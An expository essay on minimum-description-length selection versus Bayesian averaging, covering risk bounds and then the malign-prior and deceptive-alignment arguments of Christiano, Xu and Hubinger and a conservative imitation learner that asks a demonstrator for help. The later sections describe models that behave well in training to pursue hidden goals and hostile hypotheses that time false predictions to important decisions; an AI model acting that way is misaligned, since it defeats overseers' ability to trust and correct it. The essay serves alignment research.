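Brinda and Klusowski (2017), in *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties*, adapt a short proof by Jonathan Li. It starts from the square root of the likelihood ratio, √(h(x)/μ(x)). For one observation its expected value is at most Σ μ(a)√(h(a)/μ(a)), which is A(h). For n independent observations it is therefore at most A(h)ⁿ. Now add up these ratios over all hypotheses, each divided by A(h)ⁿ and multiplied by its prior weight:

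T = Σ w(h) √(h(x)/μ(x)) / A(h)ⁿ.

The expected value of T is at most Σ w(h), which is at most 1. Every term is non-negative, so the term for the selected hypothesis cannot exceed T. Taking logarithms of that inequality, doubling and rearranging gives

2n ln(1/A(ĥ)) ≤ 2 ln T + [ 2 ln(1/w(ĥ)) + ln(μ(x)/ĥ(x)) ].

By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of ln T is at most the logarithm of the expected value of T, which is at most zero. The selected hypothesis minimises the bracket, because the bracket differs from the learner's objective only by ln μ(x), which is the same for every hypothesis. The bracket is therefore at most its value for any h fixed in advance, which averages 2 ln(1/w(h)) + nD(μ‖h). Dividing by n completes the proof.

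The proof does not require μ to be on the list, though a list without μ causes other problems. The bound holds at every sample size but can be loose. In the coin example, it limits the chance of selecting a wrong coin after 1,000 tosses to 27%, while the actual chance is about 0.2%.

Replacing the bracket by its value for a fixed hypothesis also loosens the bound. *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) therefore states the theorem with the code's redundancy instead of the index. The redundancy is the code's expected excess length over the code based on the truth, and the theorem guarantees a good estimate when it is low. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) derives Barron and Cover's rates as a special case of a bound for penalised estimators with any bounded loss, including estimators that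 do not round their parameters to a grid.

### What goes wrong with the plain code

Counting the description length once changes one step of the proof. The weights in T become √w(h), and the expected value of T is then at most Σ √w(h), which can be huge or infinite even though the weights themselves sum to 1. If the sum is finite, the theorem survives with an extra term:

E[ 2 ln(1/A(ĥ)) ] ≤ index + (2/n) ln Σ √w(h),

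where the index now counts the description length once. A prior with a finite sum of this kind has light tails, meaning that its weights shrink quickly down the list. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give a sum of 2.41, which adds only 1.76/n to the bound. Weights proportional to 1/i² for the i-th hypothesis give an infinite sum. Doubling the penalty amounts to using a plain code with weights proportional to w², and these always have light tails because their square roots are proportional to the original weights.

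Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, proves a more flexible version that allows powers of w closer to 1 in exchange for a larger multiple of the index, so weights proportional to 1/i² qualify. Zhang calls the condition "rather mild" and concludes that the plain code usually converges when used with care.

Zhang also shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose there are 2m equally likely outcomes, with m far larger than the sample size n. The true, uniform distribution has prior weight 1/4. The other 3/4 is split equally among 2ⁿ rivals, each of which spreads its probability evenly over a randomly chosen half of the outcomes. If all n observations fall in a rival's half, that rival gives them 2ⁿ times the probability that the truth does. Its prior weight is smaller than the truth's by a factor of only 2ⁿ/3, so its posterior weight is three times the truth's. Each rival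 has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of having all the observations fall in its half, so on average this happens for about one of the 2ⁿ rivals.

Zhang proves that selection picks a rival over the true hypothesis at least 39% of the time, however large n is, and about 63% of the time when m is very large. The selected rival gives zero probability to half of all possible outcomes, yet the index is only (ln 4)/n. With a doubled penalty, the true hypothesis scores better than every rival from the fourth observation on.

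This example is less damaging to selection than it looks. A single rival that survived by chance would also hold three quarters of the posterior, so averaging would predict badly too, although it would still give every outcome some probability. The error is also brief, because each further observation refutes about half of the surviving rivals. The list also depends on the sample size, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that a two-part code may overfit at every sample size if its designer can change it as the data grow. But Zhang adds that a related construction, which he does not present, makes plain selection fail to converge even when the index tends to zero. The truth cannot be on such a list, because Poland and Hutter's finite error limit would then force convergence.

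Even without light tails, the plain code gets the probability of any event fixed in advance approximately right. Zhang's limit on the expected gap between the selected probability and the observed frequency is 2B + √(2B), where B is the index plus (ln 2)/n. In his example with n = 1,000, the limit is about 0.07. Selection can be badly wrong only about events that depend on the data, such as "the next outcome falls outside the half that the selected rival allows". Someone who checked the learner on a few questions chosen beforehand would probably miss these errors.

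The heavier penalty makes the learner slower to select a true but complicated hypothesis. If 60% of tosses come up heads, the learner switches from the fair coin to the 0.6 coin after 35 tosses with the plain code and after 69 with the doubled penalty. Zhang's theorem covers any penalty factor λ above 1. For λ between 1 and 2, the limit on 2 ln(1/A) is 1/(λ − 1) times the corresponding index, so a factor of 1.1 gives a limit of ten times the index. These drawbacks seem modest given that the heavier penalty removes the exponential gap.

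### Coins with well-spaced rivals

Poland and Hutter give another condition under which the plain code predicts well. It applies to lists of coins and depends on where the hypotheses lie. In their bad list, rivals lie ever closer to the truth and all have the same description length. Poland and Hutter prove that if close rivals instead have long descriptions, selection's cumulative error is at most a constant times L, the truth's description length. The exact condition is that there are constants a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 0 such that, for every k > aL + b, every rival within 2^(−k) of the true bias takes at least (k − b)/a bits to describe.

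Binary fractions satisfy the condition if a fraction with l binary digits takes at least l bits to describe. Two different fractions with at most l digits are at least 2^(−l) apart, so a rival within 2^(−k) of a shorter fraction needs at least k digits. Poland and Hutter's code uses 7 bits to describe a true bias of 3/8, which is 0.011 in binary. In their simulations, the total squared error in the probability of heads was at most half the description length of the true bias, or 3.5 here. Their proof gives a constant far larger than one half, and they guess that the best provable constant is perhaps 16.

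This prior does not have light tails. There are 2^(l−1) fractions with exactly l digits, and under Poland and Hutter's code the sum of the square roots of their weights grows with l. Good spacing can therefore help where the light-tails theorem gives no useful bound. The result also holds when the list is smoothly distorted, for example by a polynomial, so it is useful for estimating a parameter that determines the bias indirectly. For N coins in any arrangement, the cumulative error is at most of the order of N plus the description length of the truth, which is a good guarantee for a statistician testing a few hypotheses.

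It is unclear whether the most general prior qualifies. If each bias's description length is the length of its shortest program, Poland and Hutter's limit is infinite. They conjecture a sharper theorem that would give some simple biases a limit only slightly above their description length, but with a constant that can be enormous for an oddly designed programming language. They interpret their conditions as a form of prior knowledge, which seems right because someone has to know roughly how the alternatives are arranged before choosing a code that separates them.

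### Smooth families

Most statistical models have parameters that vary continuously, so a two-part code has to round them. Suppose a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses. Naming the exact number of heads takes log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth leaves 11 possible values, so naming one takes 3.5 bits. The rounding lengthens the code for the tosses by at most 0.7 bits, so the coarser grid gives a shorter code overall.

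In general, halving the grid spacing δ adds one bit per parameter, while the loss from rounding is proportional to nδ². The best spacing is therefore proportional to 1/√n, and each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. Over k parameters, this adds up to the (k/2) log₂ n term in the family's regret.

The constants are close too. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the smallest worst-case regret that any code can achieve as

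(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ,

plus a remainder that vanishes as n grows. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. A mixture with a suitable prior has the same regret. The best two-part code adds a bounded amount that depends on k and tends to zero as k grows. For a coin, the integral is π, and the formula gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses and 10.3 bits for a million. The difference between the mixture code and the best two-part code stays bounded as n increases, so the difference per observation vanishes.

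Similar code lengths do not guarantee similar predictions in general, as Hutter's shortest-program predictor showed. For independent data, the doubled-penalty theorem does connect code length to prediction error. In smooth families, it bounds the selected hypothesis's error at order (ln n)/n. The best possible order is 1/n, and the extra logarithm comes from the method of proof. Zhang removes it for penalty factors above 1 by counting mainly the hypotheses near the truth, since distant ones almost never come close to being selected. Brinda and Klusowski also obtain exact bounds of order 1/n for a range of models.

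The regret formula holds only when k is much smaller than n and the parameters behave regularly, which they do not in neural networks with redundant parameters. If we apply it anyway to a model with a billion parameters and a trillion observations, the leading term is 20 bits per parameter, or 0.02 bits per observation. With only a billion observations, it would be 15 bits per observation, and the formula would be useless as a guide.

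### Dependent data and the whole future

*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) does not assume independence. The list of hypotheses can be any countable collection of distributions over sequences that includes the true one. Hutter proves that, with probability 1, the predictions of the selected hypothesis converge to the true ones in total variation. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, including events about the infinite future such as "no 0 will ever occur again".

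His proof uses the ratio h(x)/μ(x), which approaches a limit with probability 1 as the data grow. If the limit is zero, the total code length for h eventually stays above that for the true distribution μ, and h is never selected again. If the limit is positive, an extension of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 shows that h's predictions for the whole future merge with the true ones. So when the list of hypotheses is finite, only those that predict correctly in the limit can keep being selected.

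An infinite list needs one more step, because selection might keep moving on to ever more complex hypotheses. Hutter combines all the hypotheses past some cut-off into a single mixture. If their total weight is δ and the true hypothesis has weight w, the probability that selection returns to hypotheses past the cut-off infinitely often is at most δ/w. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 2⁻³⁰, this bound is less than one in a thousand. Moving the cut-off further down the list makes the bound as small as we like.

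Averaging has the same limiting guarantee, with a much easier proof. Hutter's theorem is still useful for point-estimate learners because one-step results only cover the next prediction. A network that stops learning after training must make every later prediction with the hypothesis it has. The theorem implies that these predictions will be good if the network has trained on enough data.

It does not indicate how much is enough. For predictions h steps ahead, Hutter's limits are h times the one-step limits, or h ln(1/w) for averaging and 21h/w for selection. No such limit exists for the infinite future. Suppose the list contains "1s forever" and "1s for n steps, then 0s", and the second is true but has the longer description. Selection predicts the next symbol correctly up to step n but is wrong about the distant future throughout. Since n can be any number, the two description lengths do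 not determine when the learner will find out, and a learner frozen before step n never will.

### How much of this carries over to a rich world

A learner whose world depends on history satisfies few of these conditions, and independence is the hardest to do without. Brinda and Klusowski prove their inequality for data of any kind by treating the whole sequence as one observation, but it then limits only how far the selected hypothesis is from the truth on sequences of the length already seen. In the earlier list of 1,024 hypotheses, each rival predicts 1s until its own step and 0s afterwards. Every surviving rival therefore has zero distance from the truth on past data, even if it is about to fail. Doubling the penalty does not change which hypothesis is selected, because all the weights are equal.

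The true source in that example produces only 1s, so its observations are independent and identically distributed. The guarantee still fails because the rival hypotheses' predictions depend on the date. A regular source is therefore not enough if the learner can represent hypotheses whose predictions change at a set time.

The Hellinger bound can still apply to many learners trained on dependent data. If training consists of separate documents or episodes drawn independently from one source, each can count as a single observation, however complicated the dependence inside it. The bound then applies to new episodes from the same source, with n equal to the number of training episodes. It no longer applies if the source changes after training or if the learner's actions influence which episodes come next.

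The condition on the prior is easier to meet, because a Gaussian prior, the textbook interpretation of weight decay, has light tails. On a grid with a thousand steps per standard deviation, each weight in a network contributes ln(1,000√(8π)), or about 8.5, to the extra term 2 ln Σ √w(h). For a billion weights and a billion independent episodes, the upper bound on the error would be at least 8.5, but the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2. The theorem therefore applies, but its bound is uninformative. Networks may well predict much better than this, but that would have to be because they use far fewer bits than their weights could hold.

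Hutter's theorem does not require independence or light tails. He motivates it with non-ergodic worlds, in which a single event, such as a war, a volcanic eruption or a moment's inattention in a car, can have permanent consequences. Its main assumption is that the true hypothesis is on a countable list. For a learner that acts, he proves that the estimated value of a fixed policy converges to its true value. He warns that choosing the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea, because such a learner does not explore enough to correct its mistakes about actions it avoids.

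The number of mistakes the learner makes before it converges then depends on where the truth ranks. Hutter considers the deterministic case, in which every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence and selection uses the simplest hypothesis that fits the data so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates a hypothesis, so if the truth is the m-th simplest, selection makes at most m − 1 errors. A learner that follows the weighted majority makes at most about 2 log₂ m errors if the i-th simplest hypothesis has weight proportional to 1/i². If the truth is the fifth-simplest hypothesis, the limits are four errors for selection and about five for the majority, and if it is the thousandth, they are 999 and about 20. In the deterministic case, selection is therefore a safe substitute for averaging only if the prior ranks the truth near the top.

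## Whether a simplicity prior favours hostile hypotheses

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have argued that a prior favouring short descriptions may rank a hostile hypothesis above the true one. If they are right, averaging over hypotheses may not help much either.

### Odds that data cannot change

Like the plain and switching coins over their first 100 tosses, two hypotheses g and h that give data x the same probability keep their prior odds, because g(x) and h(x) cancel in the posterior odds

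w(g)g(x) / (w(h)h(x)).

This is true after any number of observations. Further data may refute other hypotheses and so raise the weights of these two, but both weights rise in the same proportion. Doubling the penalty on description length doesn't help either, since it still favours the shorter of two hypotheses that fit equally well.

Suppose a hostile hypothesis g and the true hypothesis h make the same predictions until a step at which each is certain of a different symbol. If g's description is b bits shorter than h's, the odds before that step are 2^b to 1 in favour of g. If no other hypotheses have survived, g's share of the mixture is 2^b/(2^b + 1).

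| Bits by which the hostile description is shorter | Selected hypothesis | Hostile share of the mixture | Squared error of averaging at the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | true | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| −1 | true | 0.333 | 0.22 |
| 1 | hostile | 0.667 | 0.89 |
| 3 | hostile | 0.889 | 1.58 |
| 10 | hostile | 0.999 | 2.00 |

A single bit raises selection's error from 0 in the first two rows to 2 in the others. Averaging's error changes more gradually. With a gap of one bit, averaging still gives the truth a third of the weight, but with a gap of ten bits its error is almost as large as selection's.

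How much that remaining weight matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts harm at the next step, the hostile one predicts none, and a precaution would prevent the harm but cause a tenth as much loss. A learner that has selected the hostile hypothesis does nothing, but one that averages takes the precaution if it gives the harm a probability above 0.1, which it does for gaps of up to three bits. If the loss from the harm is a thousand times the loss from the precaution, averaging is enough for gaps of up to nine bits, and if it is a million times, up to 19. Each extra bit in the gap roughly doubles the ratio of losses needed for the averaging learner to take the precaution.

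None of this contradicts Solomonoff's limit on total error, since one confident false prediction eliminates the hostile hypothesis, but that one prediction may be enough to do the damage. Commenters on Cole Wyeth's (2025) *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about how reassuring such bounds are. One pointed out that they also hold for a computable form of Solomonoff induction, which considers only programs of limited length and running time. Another replied that a hypothesis with goals could make its false prediction arbitrarily late, or make false predictions only about actions the learner was unlikely to take. If the learner never takes those actions, the data never test the predictions, and the prior odds never change.

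In a mixture, the truth can also gain weight by having many variants that make the same predictions. Suppose there are 1,024 such variants, each with a description ten bits longer than the hostile hypothesis. Each has 1/1,024 of the hostile hypothesis's weight, so together they equal it. In general, 2^k variants that are each k bits longer have the same total weight as the hostile hypothesis. If the 1,024 variants were only five bits longer, they would hold 97% of the mixture's weight. Selection would choose the hostile hypothesis in both cases, because it compares hypotheses one at a time and each variant has a longer description.

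By the same arithmetic, averaging over hypotheses can be more dangerous than selecting one. If there are 1,024 hostile hypotheses, each five bits longer than the only true one, selection chooses the true hypothesis, but the mixture puts 97% of its weight on hostile ones.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Christiano's argument concerns the universal prior, which Solomonoff's predictor uses to weight programs by length. He made the argument in a 2016 blog post, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts. Mark Xu goes through it in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

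The universal prior ignores running time, so a program with a large weight may do an enormous amount of computation. Xu's example is a program that predicts what a particular person will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, or the Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning. The universe may well take fewer bits to describe than the Earth, because its initial conditions are simpler, although the program then needs extra bits to pick out one person's typing. The program could also simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

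Very little code may be enough to produce such inhabitants. Xu takes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules based on their neighbours, as a rough lower bound. The rules take about 6 bytes in a suitable language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another 8, and that 2 more would specify which cell to read as output and how often. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible.

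If agents in such a world discovered that their physics was simple, they would realise that a program simulating them has some weight in the universal prior. Somebody in another universe might be using that prior to make an important decision. The agents could work out which parts of their world a short program would probably read, and take control of those parts. They would then output accurate predictions of that person's observations, which would keep their program's weight high, and change the predictions when the decision came.

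Xu argues that switching does not make this predictor's program any longer, because the program describes only a universe and a way of reading it, and the agents in that universe decide on the switch themselves. The coin whose bias changed after 100 tosses did need a longer description, because the description had to include the change.

The program still has to describe the agents' universe, however, so they need some advantage to make up for that. In Xu's account, they get one by considering fewer places the data could have come from. A program that models our universe directly has to pick out the right place from all of them, while the agents only need to consider places where someone is using the universal prior for something important. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits the agents, and that one decision in a thousand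 is important. Together these guesses give the agents an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

But on Xu's figures, the agents' universe takes at least 10 bytes, or 80 bits, to specify. Xu considers this small beside the million bytes or so that any program would need by the time we were using the prior for an important decision. Posterior odds, however, depend on the difference between two lengths, however small it is relative to the total. A program that saves 40 bits but adds 80 has 2^(−40) of its rival's weight. The agents would have to save a good deal more, perhaps by inferring much of the million bytes from the fact that the decision is important. Xu thinks it quite likely that they would control a non-trivial share of the prior, but these estimates do not establish that.

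The agents also have to know where the program reads its output. Christiano returned to this problem in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In his story, a very old civilisation finds that its physics matches a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with 22 states. It devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing whoever may be running that machine. He counts a 7-bit penalty if the civilisation has a 1% chance of deciding to try.

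His critic objected that the inhabitants could never learn how the machine writes its output, because the output has no effect on their world. In the critic's example, each of 80 output instructions might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, so guessing the right combination out of 3⁸⁰ would take about 127 bits. Christiano replied that an honest program has the same difficulty, since no simple output rule happens to read the memory of a camera on Earth. The inhabitants could build signals that are much easier to pick out than a camera's data, and could use many channels at once. This seems a good reply, because the inhabitants only have to do better than the honest program, but it leaves open whether they would, and by how many bits.

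Xu also considers whether agents with different goals would cancel each other out. They might not if one very simple universe had most of the influence. If a hundred universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1%, or they could reach some kind of bargain without contact. The computation needed for all the simulation might also deter the agents, although Xu notes that they could share this computation across many target universes.

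Two changes to the prior could make it harder for these agents to influence the learner's predictions. A speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which penalises a program that must run long enough for life to evolve, study physics and simulate other universes. However, Xu reports an argument by Hubinger that fast programs could be hostile too, since a fast way to solve a problem may be to search for another program and run it. Alternatively, the learner could choose its programming language at random, using historical details that take a lot of computation to simulate. The agents would then not know which version of the prior to target, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from concentrating on favourable versions.

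The choice of language matters because it determines which programs are short. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character outside quotation marks ten times. Nearly all of the shortest programs would then put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with a single command, so any security features of the new language would be useless. Defenders of the universal prior often reply that different versions of it converge as data accumulate, and that computers can approximate the prior even though they cannot compute it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations need not converge.

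### Are the simulators more probable than the real world?

Wyeth now thinks that the agents are attacking the prior. He used to think that if good reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be living in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it and act accordingly. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not include the assumption that it is running on a computer. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is presumably part of it, and somebody built it for a purpose. Under the universal prior, however, data from a robot's sensor is only one possibility among many, including data from the inside of a star, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify the sensor. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers needs fewer of those bits, because their interest already narrows down where the data comes from.

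On this account, the argument depends on whether the simulators save more bits than it takes to describe their physics. Wyeth is not sure they do. Their world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early (because a very late time may take many bits to specify) and have enough computing power to spare. Its inhabitants would also have to care a great deal about universes they can never visit. Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

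Wei Dai's version, which Wyeth quotes, relies on the number of simulations. Suppose that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours and that they run a trillion simulations of our world. Dai argues that each simulation would have roughly the same weight as the real world, so together they would overwhelm it. This works only in a mixture, where the weights are added and a trillion hypotheses with the same weight as the truth lead it by 40 bits. Under selection, each of them only ties with the truth. If picking out one simulation among the trillion makes its description 40 bits longer than that of the real world, the lead in the mixture disappears and the truth is selected.

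The simulators also have to interfere at a particular moment. Wyeth observes that only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so they become rarer over time. A predictor that passes enough of them without interference should eventually learn that it is not in that kind of simulation. He adds that this could take many years, and that the predictor might still allow for interference around important decisions.

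Writers disagree about how much this matters. In a 2022 essay, Charlie Steiner calls the prior malign but "not a big deal". In a 2024 essay, David Matolcsi presents the argument as a special case of a simpler one. Both essays are listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's essay, argues that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff induction. In Kosoy's view, a learner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what civilisations in simple universes would probably do. Kosoy thinks this could apply to speed priors and neural networks too, and considers it very dangerous to count on a learner being too weak to follow the argument.

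### What it costs to describe a goal

Hubinger's argument about trained networks needs no other universes. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), he considers models that behave as their trainers want during training only because this serves some other goal. He imagines a model as having three parts, namely a world model, a search procedure that finds ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Two models that both perform very well need much the same world model and much the same search procedure. If K stands for description length, most of these terms cancel, leaving

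K(aligned model) − K(deceptive model) ≈ K(intended goal) − K(other goal).

A deceptive model can have a very simple goal, while the goal its trainers intend may be complicated. Almost any goal that lies far enough in the future will do, because an agent with such a goal can work out that behaving well now will help it later. Hubinger's examples are gold coins, stamps and paperclips. The deceptive model's advantage under a simplicity prior grows with the complexity of the intended goal.

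Hubinger does not know how large the advantage is. He describes the trainers as some number of bits "underwater". He thinks a gap of ten bits might be manageable, perhaps by combining several models, while a gap of 10,000 might mean rethinking how training works. If models were random draws from the posterior, a ten-bit gap would mean that about one in 1,025 was aligned. With a gap of 10,000 bits, neither averaging nor any feasible number of draws would help.

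The comparison depends heavily on where the model stores its description of the intended goal. Hubinger assumes that every model in the comparison fully understands what the trainers want, so the deceptive model's world model must contain the intended goal or be able to work it out. An aligned model could point to that part of its own world model. If there are a million concepts to choose from, a pointer takes about 20 bits, and the deceptive model also needs some way to specify its own goal. The aligned model's description would therefore be at most about 20 bits longer than the deceptive model's, however complicated the intended goal is.

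Hubinger discusses models of this kind and thinks the pointer is harder to get right than it looks. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a human raised it. Similarly, a model might point to what a certain person says or what a certain computer records, and these can differ from what the trainers want. A pointer that is right in every case may need many more bits. So the two sides could agree on the formula but disagree about whether the gap is 20 bits or thousands.

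He does see one disadvantage for the deceptive model, which must do extra reasoning every time it acts. A prior that favoured fast computation would penalise this, but Hubinger doubts that such a prior would produce useful models. His evidence is that, among translation networks of different sizes, the smallest ones that could fit the training data did worst on new data. This does not seem very strong evidence against a speed prior in particular. A network with fewer parameters does less computation, but it also has fewer numbers to describe, so the result could equally count against one kind of simplicity.

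Kosoy has replied to Hubinger's comparison by appealing to a stronger form of realizability than having the truth among the learner's hypotheses. If the learner trains on worlds drawn from its prior, and the real world is another draw from the same prior, then training and use are the same kind of situation, so no model can behave well in one and badly in the other. Hubinger answered that a competitive system could probably not meet this condition. He also pointed out that giving the truth some prior weight is not enough if a deceptive hypothesis has more.

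Both seem right about the case they have in mind. If worlds really were drawn from the prior, a hypothesis with two thirds of the posterior would be true two thirds of the time, and a learner would be right to trust it to that degree. A prior favours hostile hypotheses too much only if it gives them more probability than the frequency with which they are true. The worry is that we live in one particular world, and the learner's prior was not chosen to match it.

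### How far counting gets us

Hubinger also makes his argument by counting. He says there is essentially one way to want exactly what the trainers want and several ways to point at it, but a huge number of other goals would lead an agent to behave well in training. He treats this count as roughly equivalent to comparing the shortest description on each side.

That is roughly true for the universal prior, because if many hypotheses form a regular family, a program only slightly longer than the description of the family can average over all its members. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* avoids the issue by defining a hypothesis's prior probability as the chance that random code produces it, so that longer programs for the same hypothesis count too. But if a learner's hypotheses do not include such averages, the number of hostile goals matters only when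 the learner itself averages over them.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that counting arguments of this kind would also prove that neural networks cannot generalise. If a network trains on 20 of 30 inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, there are 1,024 ways to label the other ten, and only one is right. If all the functions that fit the training data were equally likely, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Networks often do far better than that, so training must give some functions much more weight than others.

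This seems to defeat an argument that only counts goals. It weakens the argument from description length less, because that argument doesn't rely on equal weights, but its proponents still have to show what the weights are. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* raises a similar objection to the claim that training gives a model more information about correct predictions than about good goals. How much that difference matters depends on the prior, so the claim assumes a malign prior.

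Even a large hostile majority may do little harm to a mixture if its members err at different times. In the earlier example, 1,024 hostile hypotheses are each five bits longer than the truth and together hold 97% of the mixture. If each errs at a different step, only one hypothesis makes a false prediction at any step, and it has 1/32 of the truth's weight. All the other remaining hypotheses agree with the truth, so the mixture never gives a false prediction a probability above 1/33. If they all err at the same step, that probability is 97%. This might well happen if the simulators were interested in the same important decisions. The truth would still hold the other 3%, which could be enough to protect a learner that stops and asks for help whenever a hypothesis with that much weight disagrees.

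## Predictors that keep several hypotheses as a safety measure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that asks for help when a serious hypothesis disagrees with the others. It learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, by watching them. Its hypotheses are policies, which give the probability of each action after any history. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the world restarts after every episode. The paper drops that assumption, so one bad action can have permanent consequences.

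### Acting where the leading hypotheses agree

The learner ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to that action. When the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

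Suppose a demonstrator has turned left 60 times out of 100, and the three coins from the hundred-toss example serve as hypotheses about how often she does so. The coins with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 have posterior weights of 0.729, 0.195 and 0.076. If α is 0.1, the learner keeps the first two. It turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.4 and asks with probability 0.1. If α is 0.05, it keeps the third coin as well, so the probability of turning right falls to 0.3 and the probability of asking rises to 0.2.

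If the true policy is among the kept hypotheses, the learner never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the learner asks the demonstrator to act with probability θ, the total probability that either of them takes a given action is therefore at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking it, so an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero. Over 100 steps with θ at 0.01, no sequence of actions becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always acted.

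This protection fails if the truth drops out of the kept set, but there is a short proof that it probably won't. Let v be the truth's current posterior weight, μ(a) the true probability of the next symbol a, and m(a) the mixture's. After a occurs, the truth has posterior weight vμ(a)/m(a). The expected value of the inverse of this weight is

Σ μ(a) · m(a)/(vμ(a)) ≤ 1/v.

The inverse of the truth's posterior weight therefore never rises in expectation, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So if the truth has prior weight w, its posterior weight stays above δw forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the weights sum to 1, the chance that the truth ever leaves the kept set is at most α/w. For a truth with a 20-bit description, setting α to about one in a hundred million keeps this chance below 1%.

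The learner must also ask less often as it learns, or it would be no use. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E Σ θ³ ≤ k(24/w + 12)/α³, summing over all time steps,

where k is the number of possible actions. The probability of asking therefore tends to zero. But α has to be smaller than w, so the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. With two actions, a 20-bit truth and α = w/100, it is about 6 × 10³¹. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence a weakness and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

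In their simulation, the learner asked far less often than the theorem's limit allows. It learned to imitate a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, and it started with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. If the hypotheses started with equal weights, the theorem's limit would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

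Another theorem shows that if a bad event of any kind would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. However, the theorem's upper bound on the imitator's probability falls very slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. For the 20-bit truth and a single step, the bound is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability is below about e^(−39,000,000,000). Yet the argument from 1 + θ already shows that, in one step, the imitator's probability is at most twice the demonstrator's.

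The guarantees have three main conditions. The demonstrator's policy must be on the learner's list, and someone must estimate its prior weight well enough to set α. The theorem about bad events also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly. They hope the result still holds if the best approximation on the list rarely causes bad events, but they do not prove it.

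### What it costs to listen to every dissenter

In the earlier example of 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, each rival predicts 1s until its own step and 0s afterwards. If α is below 1/1,024, the learner keeps every survivor. At each of the first 1,023 steps, one survivor gives probability 1 to a 0 and the others give probability 1 to a 1. The lowest probability that any survivor gives to either symbol is therefore zero, and the learner has to ask. Averaging does well on this sequence because a single hypothesis that disagrees with the rest has little effect on the average.

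Christiano described a case in which ignoring a lone dissenting hypothesis would be fatal, in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post that announced the imitation learner. A learner has N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and faces N decisions. On most decisions, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest and is wrong. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true hypothesis disagrees. The learner can't tell this decision from the others, so it needs to ask about N questions, or 1/w, where w is the weight of each hypothesis. If that decision came early, a learner that averaged its hypotheses would follow the majority and cause the catastrophe.

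Cohen agreed, and added that the bound he had proved was worse than 1/w. He wrote that the example shows why error bounds for selection depend on 1/w, while those for averaging depend on its logarithm. Keeping a few more hypotheses does not make the dependence logarithmic again. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of 6/w + 3 on the squared error of a predictor that averages over any fixed number of leading hypotheses. With one hypothesis, this is static selection, so the result also improves on Poland and Hutter's bound of 21/w.

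But Cohen thought Christiano's example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of real learning. If the learner's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth would probably have predicted something else. If each answer refutes half of these rivals, 20 answers eliminate a million of them. If this phase ends, the remaining rivals are those that can predict correctly and err on purpose. The number of further questions then depends on their weight relative to the truth.

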